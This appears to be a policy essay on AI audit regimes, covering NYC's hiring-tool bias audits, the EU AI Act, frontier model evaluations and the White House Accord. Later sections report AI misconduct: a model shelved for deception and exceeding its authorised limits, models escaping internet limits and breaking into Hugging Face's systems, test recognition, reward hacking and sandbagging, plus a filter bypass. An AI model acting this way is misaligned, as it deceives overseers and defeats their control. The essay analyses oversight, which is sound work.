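New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

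Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their careers page, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The department's rules define "substantially" narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore does not apply if an employer gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, even though the score may still decide who gets the job.

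Auditors must not work for the employer or the software vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the rules do not provide for backchecks.

A first violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and later ones carry $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe between about $182,000 and $546,500. Whether these penalties deter employers depends on how likely violators are to be caught.

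### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

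The law sets no pass mark and, as DCWP confirms, requires no specific action in response to the results, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and go on using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio might help someone bring a claim under them. In such cases, American lawyers often use the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

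The four-fifths rule can mislead when groups are small. The table shows four groups from a worked example in the city's rules, which has 2,571 applicants.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 135 of 295 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

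Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, but it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The gap between Black and white men is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The four-fifths rule would not flag it. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here is fewer than 52 people, so the auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8.

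When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten applicants, no woman gets an interview.

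Pooling data from several employers can also conceal a problem. The rules let an employer use pooled data if it has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women at one company, while at each of nine others it selects 50 of 100 from each group. The ratio for women is 0.50 at the first company, but the pooled ratio is 0.95.

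*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, notes that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If an employer has too little data from real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where that data came from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of data among the problems they met. They work for Eticas, a company that built software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in the subject.

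Even a careful audit doesn't show whether a tool finds good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 with a large enough sample. A low ratio doesn't prove unlawful discrimination either, since the groups may differ in qualifications that the job requires.

### Null compliance

In the law's first months, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13 (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

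These numbers don't show that most of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit report may not use hiring software at all. It may use software but give the score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion, in which case the law doesn't cover the tool. Or it may use a covered tool illegally. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*, because the absence of a report cannot be taken as evidence of a violation.

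The compliance rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. If only 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 reports would mean that about 92% of those employers had published an audit, but if half used them, the rate would be only about 9%. The study's data cannot show which is closer to the truth, and an applicant cannot tell from a careers page.

The students may have missed some documents, but an applicant would probably have missed them too. Wright and colleagues found that the disclosures were hard for job seekers to find and use.

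Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may usually produce ratios that high, but employers may also have used their discretion to avoid publishing poor results. A company with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool, give its score less weight or conclude that the law never applied. The first two responses might help applicants, but the third would not. Any of the three could keep the bad ratio unpublished, so the published audits are not a fair sample of the software in use.

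The city could remove much of this ambiguity with a simple amendment requiring every employer that uses any software to assess applicants to publish either an audit or a short statement of why the law doesn't require one. An employer could still lie, but investigators would have a specific claim to check.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

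The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though some companies may have had more than one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

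The comparison is much like the backchecks in Gujarat, since two sets of officials examined the same companies and reached very different conclusions. It does not show how common violations are across the city, because the 32 names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with published audits. Companies that had ignored the law entirely could not appear on those lists.

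The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few, according to Timko and Schmidt. The Comptroller's staff found one reason when they called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of these test calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department could therefore expect few complaints even if violations were common. Suppose that employers unlawfully screen 10,000 applicants, that 1% of them realise it and that 5% of those call 311. If only a quarter of the calls reach the department, it will hear from about one person. These numbers are invented, except for the share of calls that got through. The 1% is probably the most important, because an employer that breaks the law by giving no notice also keeps applicants from learning that they have something to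 complain about.

One reason is that the city gave the job to an agency poorly equipped for it. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous mayor's administration had provided no new resources to compensate (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That is a fair excuse for slow progress, but it does not explain why the department made so little use of the help it had. According to DLA Piper, officials reviewing the 32 companies neither followed the department's own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

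In its response to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to send complaints to the right place, track them, consult the technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to look fully into the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because better handling of complaints does little to help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

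In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has also given it more money and staff and a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The new staff could search for violations without waiting for complaints. The number of such searches and the resulting fines would be better evidence of change than the department's budget.

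### Audit-washing and the case for weak disclosure

Critics of audits like New York's worry about *audit-washing* (a term modelled on "greenwashing"), in which a narrow audit lends credibility to a harmful system. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu discuss it in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). For example, a vendor could advertise that its software has passed an independent bias audit under New York law. The claim means little because the law has no pass mark, but a personnel manager may not know that.

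The claim is also easy to mistake for a broader one. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so software that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could have excellent impact ratios. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, alleging that its tools discriminated against him by age, race and disability. Workday denies this. In 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. A New York bias audit that met only the minimum requirements could not have settled the age claim.

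Defenders of the law reply that weak disclosure is better than none because it produces data and gives reformers a starting point. New York's experience partly supports them, since critics would have had far less evidence that enforcement was failing without the disclosures. Cornell and the ACLU could list companies only because those companies had published their audits. That list gave the department 32 companies to review, and the Comptroller could then show how much the department had missed.

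The defence depends on someone using the disclosures to improve the law and allowing for the gaps in the data, since companies with bad results may be the least likely to publish. If legislators elsewhere conclude from the published audits that hiring software is nearly always fair, the disclosures could do harm.

This evidence does not show whether the law has changed who gets hired, because Wright and colleagues looked for documents and the Comptroller examined enforcement. Published impact ratios alone would not show it either, since they could rise because vendors corrected their software or because employers with low ratios stopped publishing.

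Researchers could get better evidence by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) did this in Boston and Chicago and found that CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls from employers than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. To test an audit law, researchers would send such pairs before and after it took effect, both in the city and in similar places without the law. Researchers can no longer run the first round in New York, but another city could arrange one before adopting its own law.

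The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. The study will leave out the people that hiring software rejects unless it also covers applicants.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This approach is more direct because it bans the discrimination that New York's law only requires employers to measure. But enforcing the ban also requires evidence, and a rejected applicant in Illinois may know no more than one in New York about how the software treated other people.

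### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader requirements than New York's law but often relies on companies to check themselves. It classifies most software for screening job applicants as *high-risk*, along with systems used in areas such as education, credit and policing. The main duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, not the employer that uses it.

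Providers of hiring software use a procedure called *internal control*, which involves no outside auditor. The provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examine the system's technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy
3. verify that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

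The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on products such as toys, and registers the system in an EU database. If it later changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Some other high-risk systems need an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*. These include certain biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the official technical standards.

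Much of this procedure is what Power calls control of control, because the provider checks its own management system and documents. But the documentation has to include test results, and the Act requires providers to look for biases in their data and take steps to reduce them. A New York employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the software, whereas a European provider may not lawfully market a system it finds doesn't meet the requirements. The provider makes that judgement itself, however, and outsiders do not see most of the evidence. National authorities can demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

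The Act also handles null compliance better. A provider can argue that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Under the Act as adopted, the provider must write down its reasons and register the system anyway, so outsiders can at least see that it has claimed an exemption. A tool that profiles applicants to rank them cannot use this exemption. In 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempt systems, which would make European exemptions almost as hard to see as New York's.

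The duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and the member states both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. On that timetable, the rules will not bind providers of hiring software for at least another year, and researchers will have to wait longer to study the effects.

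Nobody yet knows how honestly providers will assess themselves or how often national authorities will look at the results. An authority could check the providers' honesty by retesting a random sample of registered systems and comparing its results with theirs, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat. If the providers' results were consistently more favourable, the case for outside auditors would be much stronger.

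Outside auditors may not solve the problem. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a study of European and British laws on auditing online platforms, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that traditional auditing firms may reduce ambitious methods to standard routines, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. New York already requires an independent auditor, but an auditor can calculate every required ratio correctly and still miss discrimination among the ten people who get interviews.

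## What happens to the findings of frontier AI evaluations

Outside evaluators test frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or misleading users. As with New York's bias audits, a bad result protects people only if somebody acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues found no specific public response from the company to 86% of the significant risks that evaluators had reported. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it.

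### How a result should affect a release

Evaluators include universities, private firms, non-profits and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. One non-profit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

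Leading developers have *safety frameworks*, policies that describe which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do about them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm companies' claims about dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Suppose evaluators find that a model could guide a novice through a dangerous experiment. The developer should add a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for this help, and let the evaluators try to get past it. If they succeed, the developer should delay the release until the safeguard works. If the model could not have helped the novice, the developer is right to do nothing.

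Evaluators need to test a model both with and without its safeguards. When a finished product refuses a request, evaluators cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone later gets past the filter. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), outsiders mostly test models with the safeguards in place.

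Safety frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom in how they respond to evaluation findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them between 8% and 35% and found commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some frameworks lacked thresholds or didn't make clear who decides.

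The company may even decide how serious an outsider's finding is. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement at Google DeepMind in which the company received the outside testers' analyses and raw data, and its own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that results also go out of date, because companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access to retest them.

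### How often companies respond in public

Casper and colleagues collected evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
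| Of those, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 |

The coding is harder to dismiss because the researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance and used the developers' own safety frameworks to judge what might be a hazard. Companies therefore cannot easily object that the standard came from outside.

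A company counted as having responded only if it made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and say explicitly what had prompted it. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model gave useful help to hackers, a company that said publicly it had retrained its filter because of the report would count. A company that retrained the filter without saying so, or only promised to keep improving safety, would not.

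By this definition, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. The study cannot detect private fixes, so the true share could be much higher. If companies privately fixed a share *p* of the other 154 problems, the share they dealt with is

$$\frac{25+154p}{179}$$

If the companies privately fixed half of the 154, they dealt with about 57% of all the findings, and fixing just 65 would have been enough for a majority. The study is therefore good evidence that companies rarely report publicly how they responded, but weak evidence that they ignore what evaluators tell them.

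Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet about findings. For example, a detailed account of a repaired security flaw may help attackers find similar ones. But silence leaves outsiders with the same ambiguity as null compliance in New York.

The choice of reports may also make companies look less responsive than they are. If an evaluator privately tells a developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may go unpublished and so be left out of the count. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. But a public response doesn't prove that the risk fell, since the new safeguard may not work.

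Governments did little more with the findings than companies did. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying the remedy and following up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. The Bangladesh Accord already used procedures of this kind.

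Evaluators could count the private fixes by testing current models for the same 154 problems. They would need new versions of the tests, in case developers had trained their models on the originals.

### Tests that changed a release

Government testers have found problems that developers then fixed. In September 2025, Anthropic said that the British and American institutes had tested the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models before release. The testers found a general way past the filters, and Anthropic said it redesigned the system instead of just patching that weakness. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

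Both accounts come from companies with an interest in appearing responsive, but they are fairly good evidence because the companies described specific faults and credited the testers. A filter is much easier to change than a launch date, so these cases don't show what a company would do about a problem it couldn't fix quickly.

A year later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised limits and one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

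OpenAI gave up a planned product because of these results, which is strong evidence that the tests were more than a ritual. But they were OpenAI's own tests, so the episode does not show that the company would have cancelled the launch because of an outsider's finding. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Without that report, people outside the company might not have known about the decision, so a study of public responses can miss cases like this one.

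Cancelling a model's release also does not prevent harm from its use inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, which reveals little about how developers use them internally. During an internal test, for example, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

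Incidents like this one may influence developers more than evaluation reports do. After a series of them, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) to improve safety. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes *risk reports* in which, as in a safety case, it argues that the risk from its models is low. One danger they cover is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for this is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such progress and AI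 is a plausible cause.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

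METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was true of its central estimate but misleading, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In a separate assessment of progress up to October, most of METR's team put the acceleration at about 2, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A reviewer with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

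The public cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying these details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

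METR's access still gave it more information than documents alone would have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only documents can find a weak argument but may miss a false factual claim, as with the Nimrod safety case.

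In the week that METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already close to declaring the threshold met.

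METR's review of an earlier risk report, from February 2026, had a clearer effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Correcting a risk report does not make a model safer, but it helps people who rely on the report to judge the risk.

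### Getting from a score to a safety claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60% of the questions in a virology test and concludes that the model poses no serious biological risk. A reader cannot judge that conclusion without knowing how experts score on the same questions, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and whether the questions resemble the work an attacker would have to do. It would also help to know what score would have led the developer to a different conclusion, because if no score would have, the test could not have affected the conclusion.

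*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses developers of not explaining how their results support their conclusions. The Military Aviation Authority made a similar complaint about safety cases that collected evidence without an argument to connect it. The conclusions may still be true, since a developer may have sound reasons that it did not publish, but outsiders cannot check unpublished reasoning for mistakes.

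Some of the most detailed reports also have these gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on some points, such as giving example questions and listing the test conditions.

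Many developers publish no results at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), and only nine had them by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately, so the figure measures only disclosure.

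Before a test, developers could write down which results would lead them to add a safeguard or delay a release. Readers could then compare the decision with the plan. This would stop a company from choosing its interpretation after seeing the score, though it would not prove that the test measured the right thing.

### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test. Models sometimes write during a task that they are probably being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of its automated tests. The true rate of recognition may be higher, because a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

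Test recognition affects the result more the more often it happens and the more it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.7%, which is only slightly too low. If it recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1% and could badly underestimate the danger. The TSA had the same problem when airport screeners knew the testers' bag.

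Models can also cheat by getting a high score without doing the task as the test's designers intended. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. A single overall rate would have hidden that difference.

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 honestly and cheats on another 20, its score will be 60% unless somebody checks how it got the answers. A model could also do worse than it is able to, which is the more serious error for a safety test because it would hide a dangerous ability.

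Evaluators have started to check whether models cheat or deliberately underperform on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model gave METR further reassurance, but METR had to trust that those answers were accurate.

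Developers may also unintentionally weaken a test if they keep adjusting a model until it passes, as Goodhart's law predicts. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the published tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This is partly a means–ends gap like those Bromley and Powell describe, because evaluators can run a test exactly as planned without knowing how well it predicts the danger.

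### Security theatre and safetywashing in 2024

In the 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed research and public accounts of *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave, as an attacker might. They found that companies used the word for very different activities, which varied in their purpose, in what the testers examined and in what decisions followed. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but warned that presenting it as a remedy for every risk would "verge on security theater".

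They were right to criticise vague claims, because a company that says only that experts red-teamed its model doesn't tell the public what the experts found or whether anyone fixed it. But red-teaming is not theatre when it leads to repairs, as it did with the filters that the British and American institutes tested. Casper and colleagues have since made the charge more precise by tracking individual findings and looking for a response to each.

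Evaluation has also become more ambitious. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, giving them a prompt as a user would. Evaluators now also test how models use software tools to carry out long tasks. METR's role has changed too. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its early work with them had been informal pilots or research that provided no meaningful oversight. By November 2026, METR was publicly disagreeing with part of a developer's risk report.

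Some critics think the main problem with evaluations is where they place the burden of proof, which even accurate tests would not change. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that evaluation lets companies continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. It also quotes the British institute's statement that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The institute is open about this limit, and a developer who cited the tests as proof that a model is safe would be misusing them.

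The other paper, *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress in safety. The team combined many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including one that tested whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a developer could raise its safety score by building a more capable model. People can benefit from that improvement, because the model makes fewer false statements, but it is not evidence of separate progress on safety. Other benchmarks, including some for bias, had little correlation with capability.

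The two evaluations that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have avoided this fault. Astra did worse on both than its predecessor, which would be surprising if they mainly measured general capability. However, this is only one comparison between two models. Researchers could repeat the 2024 analysis with the tests that companies now use to decide whether to release a model, if the companies published enough scores.

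## Outside auditors for frontier AI companies

An evaluation usually tests a model, while an *audit* of an AI company also looks at how the company trains its models, protects them from theft and decides when to release them. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits. How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, what they compare it with and how freely they can report what they find.

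### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that keep them from breaking into computer systems
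2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The plan at least makes someone responsible for following up bad results. Companies rarely do this in public when outside evaluators report a risk. But the internal team, the auditor and the board committee all depend on the controls in the first layer. If a monitoring program cannot recognise a dangerous action, an auditor who only checks that the program is running will still approve it. A better audit would include a covert test, such as having a harmless AI agent try to reach a forbidden server to see whether anyone notices.

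The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

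An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to apply. If the auditor helps write them, the standards may be better, but the auditor will later be judging its own advice. A company could also set the minimum standard at whatever it already does, so the first audit would find that nothing needed to change. One advantage of hiring early is that the auditor can record how the company works before the new controls start, and later say what difference they made.

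The board committees may have little to review in January. An auditor who watches the controls for three months, about the shortest period for a Type II SOC 2 report, could not finish before the end of April. Because no date is set for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes, a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has tested anything.

The auditor's job is slightly unclear. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring models would require continuous access, but the Accord itself calls for the auditor to assess controls, which might take a few weeks.

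### What state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It does not require an outside audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, the reasoning is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to verify what the companies say.

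California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, for example if a company makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. An auditor's report could help prove such a case. But the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a report that a company followed its framework and still built a dangerous model would not by itself show a violation.

Three states passed laws about AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that suggested wording for the Illinois law and testified in favor of the California ones.

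| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits |
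| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study how to license auditors |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. The Californian laws regulate the auditors, and Virginia's could lead to a licensing bill in early 2027. If California opens its register before the working groups finish, it will list auditors without showing whether they are competent.

Publishing an audit lets customers, insurers and journalists react to a bad result. The Accord offers less, since it sends a bad report to a committee of the company's own board. But New York's bias audits showed that publication alone does not fix problems. A regulator that receives a bad report also needs the power to order a repair or delay a release.

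### What auditors would compare a company with

The most obvious standard for an audit is the company's own safety framework, which is already published and which SB 53 requires the company to follow. These frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. None scored above 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%.

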